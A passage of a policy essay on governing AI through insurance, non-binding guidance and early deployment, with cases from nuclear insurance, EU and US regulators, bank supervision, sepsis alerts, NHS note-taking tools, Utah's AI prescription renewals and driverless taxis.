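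Nuclear power resembles AI most closely in its losses, which are rare and could exceed what private insurers can pay. Frontier AI developers, like nuclear operators, are also few, so a government could identify them and make them contribute to a fund. Nuclear insurers set sensible prices with very little data. They estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which later research found to be roughly right. A government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

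But those insurers could inspect about a hundred similar reactors at known sites, under a single federal regulator. A nuclear accident or a bombing usually has an obvious place and time. A faulty AI model could cause small losses at thousands of businesses over several months, and officials would have to decide which losses belonged to the same event. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed a much simpler case, about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, until January 2024. They disagreed largely over whether the attack counted as an act of war.

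CSIS proposes preparing a backstop in advance and says it would cost nothing if the optimists are right. That overlooks moral hazard, since a developer that expects a rescue may take less care even if no catastrophe happens. Trout and colleagues see evidence of this in the American terrorism insurance scheme, and CSIS prefers the nuclear model, in which companies lose their own money first.

China's government has decided to expand AI cover without waiting for better loss data. In guidelines issued on 2 March 2026, four agencies made AI a priority for specialised insurance, called for a national system of risk reserves and named three regions for trials. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers claims that AI-generated content infringes intellectual property or damages someone's reputation. State support can make policies available sooner, because public reserves reduce an insurer's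 exposure to a single very bad year, but it does not reduce adverse selection or moral hazard.

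## Whether guidance can stand in for standards and law

Guidance is advice or a statement of expectations that an authority or industry body issues and that is not legally binding. It does not require the loss records that insurance needs or the vote by national bodies that a European standard needs. An authority can publish it as soon as its staff agree, and can rewrite it when the technology changes. But a hospital or bank may ignore it, and some authorities have been as late with guidance as committees have been with standards.

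### How optional advice gains force

Bank supervisors get banks to follow guidance mainly by asking about it. According to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported more pointed questions in October. American regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether AI agents helped defend their networks, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. A manager who expects an examiner to ask for a list of the bank's AI agents will probably draw one up, even if no rule requires it.

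State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks. In September the agencies' umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Banks can now prepare for those questions.

Buyers can make guidance a contractual duty. A hospital could require the developer of its scan reader to follow a named piece of guidance, and sue if the developer did not. Since the end of 2017, US Defense Department contracts have required suppliers that hold sensitive information to follow cybersecurity guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppliers judged their own compliance, and in 2019 the department's inspector general reported that they did not apply the required security controls consistently. The department has since begun to require outside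 certification for some contracts.

Courts may treat guidance as evidence of reasonable care. Suppose a health authority advises hospitals to have a pharmacist check every drug dose that a chatbot suggests. If an unchecked dose harms a patient, the hospital will have to explain why it ignored the advice. But doing what everyone else does is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply radios.

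Legislators can also reward companies for following guidance. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A Texas AI law, in effect since January 2026, offers some protection to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's latest guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Referring to the latest version keeps the law current, but it also lets a federal agency change the terms of a Texan defence without a vote in Texas. Referring to a fixed version would avoid that, but the version might go out of date, like the ozone standard in Marchant's example.

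In each of these cases, something binding backs the advice, whether a contract, a statute, the law of negligence or a supervisor's right to examine a bank. Without that backing, an organisation that ignores guidance risks little more than embarrassment.

### Four cases compared

The four examples in the table differ mainly in the authority behind them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States.

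| Guidance | Time to issue | Time to revise | Who must heed it | Evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | 25 months from Congress's instruction | 18 months to a supplement on generative AI | Nobody, unless a contract or another law refers to it | Texas legislators built a legal defence on the supplement |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Just over 9 months of drafting | 15 months to a published interpretation of one commitment | Companies that sign it | Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused |
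| FDA guidance on change plans, December 2024 | 23 months from Congress's authorisation, 68 from the FDA's first proposal | 8 months to a reissued version | Device makers that choose to submit a plan | The FDA has authorised devices with such plans since 2020 |
| US bank guidance on model risk, April 2011 | 11 years after the first federal guidance on validating models | 15 years | Formally nobody, in practice large banks | Banks and their suppliers relied on it heavily |

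In its framework, NIST asks organisations to govern their use of AI and to map, measure and manage the risks. This advice is general enough to suit almost any organisation, but its generality is also a weakness. The hospital and its chatbot's developer could both follow the framework whether they tested 50 letters or 50,000, because NIST sets no pass mark and issues no certificate. The supplement on generative AI is more concrete, with 12 kinds of risk and just over 200 suggested actions, but each organisation still chooses which actions apply.

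The framework's content also depends on politics. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Other guidance was withdrawn altogether after the 2024 election. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website. The law against discrimination had not changed, but employers lost the agency's explanation of how the law applied to those tools.

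The EU's Code of Practice is more specific and supports a law. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Code gives companies a way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. They finished on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and just over three weeks before the duties began. The Code still took far less time to write than the first AI standard, which took 38 months.

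Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, and the Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. But as the European Parliament notes, the Code does not give them the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do. Companies can also choose how much of it to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all, though it still has to comply with the AI Act.

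Even a detailed code leaves room for argument. One commitment in the EU's GPAI Code of Practice requires developers to allocate four responsibilities for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is devoted entirely to interpreting that commitment. It uses the methods lawyers apply to statutes, such as considering the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the rule, and ends with a detailed checklist. By the time it appeared, developers had been interpreting the commitment on their own for fifteen months.

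### A plan for changes agreed in advance

The FDA's guidance explains how a developer can update an approved product without starting the approval again, a problem that neither NIST nor the EU's Code solves. The developer submits a change plan with its device. The plan sets out the changes the developer expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan may need one.

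For the hospital's scan reader, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner. It could require the developer to test the new version on 500 scans that each contain a tumour, and to show with 95 per cent confidence that it finds more than 90 per cent of tumours. The new version would have to find at least 462 of the 500, because a system that finds exactly 90 per cent on average could easily find a few more than 450 by luck. The hospital could have the update as soon as the new version passed the developer's test. If the developer wanted to use the software on children, it would have to go back to the FDA.

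This is the most specific of the four examples, because the developer and the regulator agree on a test for one product with one defined use. Submitting a plan is optional, but once the FDA has authorised one, it sets the limits within which the developer can change the product without a new application.

A change plan agreed in advance would work poorly for a hospital's general chatbot. Its developer may replace the underlying model with one that behaves differently on thousands of tasks, and nobody could list those differences beforehand, let alone agree on a test for each. The FDA's guidance on change plans was also slow to arrive, becoming final almost five years after the agency authorised heart ultrasound software with such a plan in February 2020. That case shows that the method was workable, but not how many developers have adopted it.

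### Bank guidance that left out generative AI

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance to banks on managing model risk. This is the risk of losing money or making poor decisions because a quantitative model is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the same guidance in 2017. Banks and their service providers came to rely on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

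Its central idea was "effective challenge", in which experts who did not build a model, but have enough standing to force changes, look for its faults. They examine the reasoning behind the model and compare its predictions with later outcomes. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 3 per cent of 10,000 borrowers will default. If defaults were independent, the total would seldom differ from 300 by more than about 35 through chance alone. If 420 borrowers default, the experts have good reason to suspect the model, although a recession could also explain the difference.

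This method does not depend on a particular kind of statistics, which helps explain why the guidance lasted fifteen years. It worked for simple credit scores and later for machine learning because lenders could eventually check predictions against whether borrowers repaid. A chatbot's summary of a borrower's file has no comparable outcome to check it against.

The regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and testing against real outcomes, and still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has federal guidance on how to check a machine-learning model that scores borrowers, but for an agent that gathers the borrowers' documents, it has only an instruction to rely on its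 existing risk management.

The revision also weakened the advice that remained. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, for example by skipping validation. They can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe banking practice, such as reckless lending based on an unchecked model.

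Bankers disagreed about the exclusion. An opinion piece in American Banker (2026) complained that it left them to sort out AI agents for themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interpreted regulators as saying that AI was changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, and argued that banks still had to deal with the risks. Stanley is right about banks' legal duty, but fast change is a poor reason for regulators to stay silent, because they can publish provisional guidance when definitive guidance is impractical.

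The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had asked a similar question in 2021, when, according to the CFPB (the American consumer finance regulator), five agencies sought views on AI in finance, including whether banks needed anything clarified.

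OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a provisional framework for bank examiners on 4 November, six and a half months after the April guidance. The title comes from a presidential order that uses "super intelligence" for what earlier law called artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) covers generative systems and agents under sixteen headings, from permitted uses to internal audit, and tells examiners to expect regular updates. OCC staff wrote the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.

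The OCC framework's most useful advice is to judge a system by what could go wrong and how much freedom it has, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents, and that will still be true of the next generation of models. The rest of the framework is much looser. A bank "may" document what an agent is for, and the strength of its controls "could" increase with the possible harm. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no requirements or even supervisory expectations, but shows what examiners may consider.

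The guidance's influence will depend on how hard examiners press banks to follow it, and recent federal policies have made that more difficult. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. State attorneys general have gone further and asked Congress to act, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

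### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Most guidance on AI has had no stated means of enforcement. *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, surveyed 634 non-binding AI programmes published around the world up to 2019, including principles, codes and voluntary standards. Only about three in ten mentioned any mechanism for enforcing the programme or putting it into practice. The share with a working mechanism could be higher, since an organisation may press its members privately, or lower, since a mechanism on paper may never be used. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it does not cover the promises about frontier AI that companies and governments have made since.

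In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A later study examined some of these commitments.

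In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on this measure, so the other five averaged a little over 50 per cent.

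These scores measure disclosure more reliably than conduct. A company could protect its weights well but score zero because it published nothing, partly to avoid helping thieves. Another could publish an impressive policy that its engineers ignore. The study can't distinguish these cases, but neither could a customer or a legislator. The hospital has little reason to trust a promise that nobody outside the company can check, even if the company is keeping it.

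Clearer promises are easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe AI risks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. It was easy to see that the other eight had not published one, but much harder to judge whether the twelve policies were good or whether the companies followed them.

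The same difficulty remains in Europe, where the promises are now backed by law. In an open letter described by Uuk in November 2026, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties for frontier developers rest on the companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to develop the ability to verify claims, such as those about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to move from requests for information to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

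The Commission has started by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies changed as a result. This is more than the White House could demand under the 2023 commitments, but the answers will again come from the companies themselves.

### European guidelines that arrived late

A company has to know whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to it before it can prepare for them. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on this by 2 February 2026, six months before the duties were due to start. Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission missed that date and then warned of further delay, saying it wanted to take account of as much feedback as possible.

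The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, fifteen weeks late and only as a draft for comment. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Companies' duties under the law were originally due to begin on 2 August, ten days after the extended deadline.

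The draft deals with questions that companies need answered. A product such as the hospital's scan reader is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. For hiring and credit scoring, the law lists the high-risk uses but exempts some systems, such as those that only do a narrow preparatory task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks applicants by profiling them would not. A company that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in a public database. A wrong guess about whether a system qualifies could be expensive for the company and leave job applicants unprotected.

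The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) also shows how much influence a non-binding text can have. It is described in the text as a document published for feedback, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, and by late July Secure Privacy was already calling the draft the reference text for every decision on classification. A company has little choice but to follow the draft, because it can't wait for a court ruling that may take years.

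The missing guidelines also helped delay the law. More than 110 European businesses asked for a two-year pause, largely because they lacked guidance and standards, and Duball says the Commission's lag played a key role in speeding up the law that postponed the duties. The late guidelines can't have been the original reason for the delay, because the Commission proposed it in November 2025, when the technical standards were already late but the guidelines weren't due for another eleven weeks. But once the Commission had missed its own deadline as well, it was harder to argue that companies should have been ready.

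Other guidance under the AI Act came out before the duties it covered took effect, but left companies little time to use it. From 2 August 2026, companies had to tell people when they were dealing with certain AI systems. The Commission published its guidelines on these duties on 20 July, only thirteen days earlier, as Piñeiro reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026). A hospital could probably add a notice to its chatbot in that time, but a developer could not redesign a product.

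### Which tasks guidance can cover, and for how long

Guidance has been specific enough for keeping records, assigning responsibility, limiting what a system may do, and making planned changes to a product with one defined use. Advice on the first three can last for many years if the authority writes it around consequences and duties instead of particular models, as the 2011 bank guidance did. Product tests need closer attention, and the FDA's method works because the developer and the regulator agree on the test before the product changes.

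For general-purpose models, guidance has served only as a stopgap. The EU's Code was available within about nine months and has given developers a common set of commitments for seventeen months. Nobody has yet written guidance for hospitals on how often a general chatbot may give a dangerous answer, or for regulators on what result proves a frontier model safe. An authority can publish sooner than a standards committee, but it faces the same lack of test methods that delayed the standards.

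Supporters of guidance argue that nothing else can change quickly enough. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it doubled nearly twice between the American banking guidance of April and the OCC's framework of November. At that rate, it would double more than ten times in the 38 months that the first European AI standard took. Early guidance also lets organisations learn before legislators write rules into law. In Seoul, for instance, companies voluntarily promised to publish safety policies similar to those that Illinois will soon require.

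Authorities can revise guidance in months, but the bank regulators took fifteen years to revise theirs and then left out the newest systems. Legislation can also move quickly. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. That law mostly changed dates, which is easier than agreeing on new duties, but its speed suggests that legislators are slow partly because they don't treat the matter as urgent.

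Critics worry that guidance makes binding rules seem less urgent. A government can point to a voluntary code as proof that it has acted, and companies can ask it to wait and see whether the code works. The evidence is mixed. The EU's Code did not replace a law, because the AI Act's duties applied to general-purpose models whether or not their developers signed. The absence of guidance on the Act's high-risk duties strengthened the case for delaying them. The danger is greatest where guidance is the only protection, as with the White House commitments, or where legislators accept that a law can't begin until every explanatory document is ready.

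Guidance can fill in the details of a duty for a year or two, or longer where the details change slowly, if someone outside the company can check the work and impose a penalty. Suppliers to the Defense Department were bound by contract but checked themselves, and the department found that this was not enough. The bank guidance was never law, but banks took it seriously because examiners could visit and ask for evidence. The FDA can refuse to authorise a device, which gives a developer good reason to propose a serious test.

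The Commission is trying a better sequence with another part of the AI Act. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk AI, including banks that score borrowers, must first assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. Uuk reports that the Commission has published a draft form for this assessment, invited comments until 15 January 2027 and asked for volunteers to test it. Organisations must use the final version and send the results to the authorities. If the Commission finishes the form by summer 2027, banks will have several months to practise with it before the duty begins.

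## What happens when tasks are automated first

People often hand tasks to AI before anyone has written guidance or standards for them. Whether they need permission depends on the task. California requires permits for driverless taxis, and American law normally requires a licensed clinician to authorise a prescription. Nobody needs a permit to have a chatbot draft a contract, write software or run an AI experiment. Discrimination and negligence law still cover that work, but they usually take effect only after someone has suffered harm and complained.

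Medicine requires permission for more tasks than most fields do, yet AI tools have repeatedly reached patients there ahead of the evidence.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released its sepsis tool, which scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

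The tool missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent), while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63 per cent chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Alerts are most useful for patients whom doctors have overlooked, but the tool flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

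Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, the tool could get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor was already treating. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he considered its definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

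The Michigan result comes from one health system. Other outside tests of the same tool produced figures from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not have known where in that range its own result would fall without testing the tool on its patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but nobody had published an outside test covering several health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to Epic's own figures, and the new version beat the old one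 at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, staff would still have to assess about four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Hospitals that switched early therefore got a better tool, though they had little evidence for this beyond Epic's own figures. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results came out. A hospital that has built its routines around an alert has to retrain staff to replace it, and a poor alert is hard to recognise because some patients with sepsis would die even with a good one.

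Widespread use had also made the second version harder to test. Ideally, researchers would have run both versions without showing staff the scores, but Wong and colleagues report that this was not feasible because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and taken a sample to look for infection. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so it could help cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis and therefore appear correct. Recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so this effect was probably small, but all four health systems had already been using the first version. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

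### Note-taking tools in the NHS

Ambient scribes are AI tools that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. They save doctors time. But the next doctor to see the patient may rely on the note, so if the tool mishears 15 milligrams as 50, the error can harm the patient weeks later.

NHS England published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* on 27 April 2025. In a letter that June, the NHS's national chief clinical information officer wrote that several tools were in widespread clinical use despite not complying with NHS standards, Tech Monitor reported. The officer told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers of such tools, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*. The letter is good evidence that adoption had outpaced compliance, but it doesn't establish how many doctors used the tools or whether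 any patient was harmed.

The authorities added the missing rules while use continued. A registry of suppliers opened on 16 January 2026, and NHS England promised further guidance throughout 2026 and 2027, including advice on evaluation and monitoring. Suppliers and hospitals lacked clear advice on when a scribe counts as a medical device until the medicines regulator published it on 29 July 2026, fifteen months after the first guidance. NHS England told hospital managers about the new advice in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

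Suppliers certify themselves for the registry, so a listing is more a supplier's promise than evidence of an inspection. NHS England also wrote its guidance for organisations adopting a product, not for staff using unauthorised apps, even though a hospital has the least control over those staff.

By mid-2025 the government was preparing to speed up the introduction of AI scribes. Most hospitals were choosing between suppliers rather than deciding whether to use a scribe at all, even though the NHS had not finished deciding what a safe scribe was. Widespread use may well be the right outcome, because doctors spend a great deal of time on notes.

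### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 190 common medicines. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The AI may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

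Under the plan, a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, after which the AI may act alone while the company checks a random 10 per cent of cases, Fortune (2026) reported. Doctronic says its AI agrees with human clinicians 99.2 per cent of the time. That would mean about two disagreements in every 250 renewals, though the clinician could be the one who is wrong.

These checks could easily miss rare errors. Even if all 250 renewals in a category were correct, the state could be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate was below about 1.2 per cent. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 unsupervised renewals would include about ten dangerous ones, and a random 10 per cent sample would have a 35 per cent chance of missing all ten. Pharmacists and patients might notice some of them, but the plan should not depend on that.

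About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to an update in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with clinicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, which the state thought unlikely to harm typical users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later stages.

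Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI. The company told Fortune that this holds the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor, but a policy can't establish that, because malpractice insurance normally pays what the insured party already owes by law. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not decided whether the company behind the AI bears a doctor's responsibility, mostly because nobody had asked them to. A patient harmed by a wrong renewal might therefore have to win the first ruling on that question before the policy paid anything. The insurer also had to price the policy without any history of similar claims.

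Utah's medical board wanted the state's AI prescription pilot halted, Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. Instead, by October the state had pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

The board's concern about the thin evidence is reasonable, but Utah's approach is better than what happened with the sepsis alert or the scribes. The state knows which company is using the AI and for which medicines, receives monthly reports, and can change the terms if it sees a problem. The main weakness of this approach is that most of the safety data comes from Doctronic. An independent clinician could recheck a sample of renewals without slowing the pilot much.

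### Doctors' skills after AI arrives

A hospital that automates a task usually counts on its staff to take over if the software fails, which works only if they can still do the task well. The best-known evidence that they might not comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage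 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the software and paid less attention without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies they did nearly doubled. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

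A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate decline, since its 95 per cent interval is compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent. The seven less experienced doctors also showed no significant change, but three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

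Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish conditions are more relevant to a hospital worried about a software failure, because its doctors would be using AI every day when the failure happened. The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study.

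The Polish figures also show a problem with measuring what AI adds. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was 2.9 percentage points higher than the rate without AI at the same clinics in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the rate before AI arrived. The second difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it doesn't prove that AI made care worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest, however, that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already deteriorated. A hospital that wants a fair comparison has to record its doctors' performance before it installs the software.

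### Driverless cars in California

Driving is the strongest case for deploying AI before its safety is proven. Test driving alone could not prove self-driving cars safe within a reasonable time, so California let companies carry passengers under permits it could suspend.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, finding that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The company stopped its driverless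 service across the country, and General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept its permits and accumulated evidence, though little at first. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledged that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes. Waymo then worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims against its cars with claims against human drivers in the same postal areas. Over the first 3.8 million miles without a human driver, Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) warns that the human figure may be inaccurate because it rests on estimated mileage.

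*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a second study, which covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety equipment, it had 86 per cent and 90 per cent fewer, respectively.

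The injury figure rests on two claims, where Swiss Re would have expected about 26 from human drivers. Chance variation in those two claims alone means the reduction could be anywhere from about 72 to 99 per cent, though even 72 per cent would be a large improvement. Waymo supplied the claims data and helped write the study, but it would be hard for the company to hide many injuries because people hurt by its cars have good reason to claim. A separate comparison using police reports over 7.1 million miles found that Waymo had 55 per cent fewer reported crashes and 80 per cent fewer crashes that caused injury.

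Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. An insurer can now divide claims by miles, which insurers of other AI systems cannot do. Setting an exact price is still difficult because there are so few claims. The second study recorded nine for property damage, and the square-root rule actuaries use would give Waymo's own record a weight of only 9 per cent. At the same claim rate, 200 million miles would produce about 71 claims and a weight of 26 per cent. An insurer would therefore still have to rely heavily on other information to set a premium, even though Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers in these cities. The insurer would also have to decide how far the record applies in a city with snow.

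Several conditions made this possible, and the table compares them with those for two other uses of AI.

| | Driverless taxis | Sepsis alerts | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of use | Companies log every mile | Hospitals can count patients and alerts | Suppliers and employers hold the records and seldom publish them |
| When failure shows | Usually at once, in a crash | Within days, but treatment affects the result | Perhaps never, if the software rejects a good applicant |
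| Human performance for comparison | Many years of insurance claims | Weak once staff rely on alerts | Patchy, and human recruiters are biased too |
| Who can stop it | A state agency, within weeks | Each hospital | Each employer, or a court after years |

It also helped that Waymo owns and runs its cars, because the company that writes the software faces most of the claims and can ground the fleet. A general chatbot has one developer but thousands of deployers, so no single organisation sees all the uses and all the harm.

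Any judgement of the policy should include Cruise as well as Waymo, the company that succeeded. The same policy put Cruise's cars on the road, and the state learned about their dangerous behaviour after one had dragged a pedestrian. California could limit the damage because one crash harmed one person and an agency had the power to act. Even so, officials needed accurate information from the company, and deploying first gives companies a reason to withhold bad news when regulators most need it.

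### Who pays for mistakes in office work

No agency grants permits for most office work, so who pays for an AI's mistake depends on contracts and the courts. Large AI developers' standard terms for business customers typically cap the developer's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and tend to exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Many developers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but that promise does not cover ordinary mistakes.

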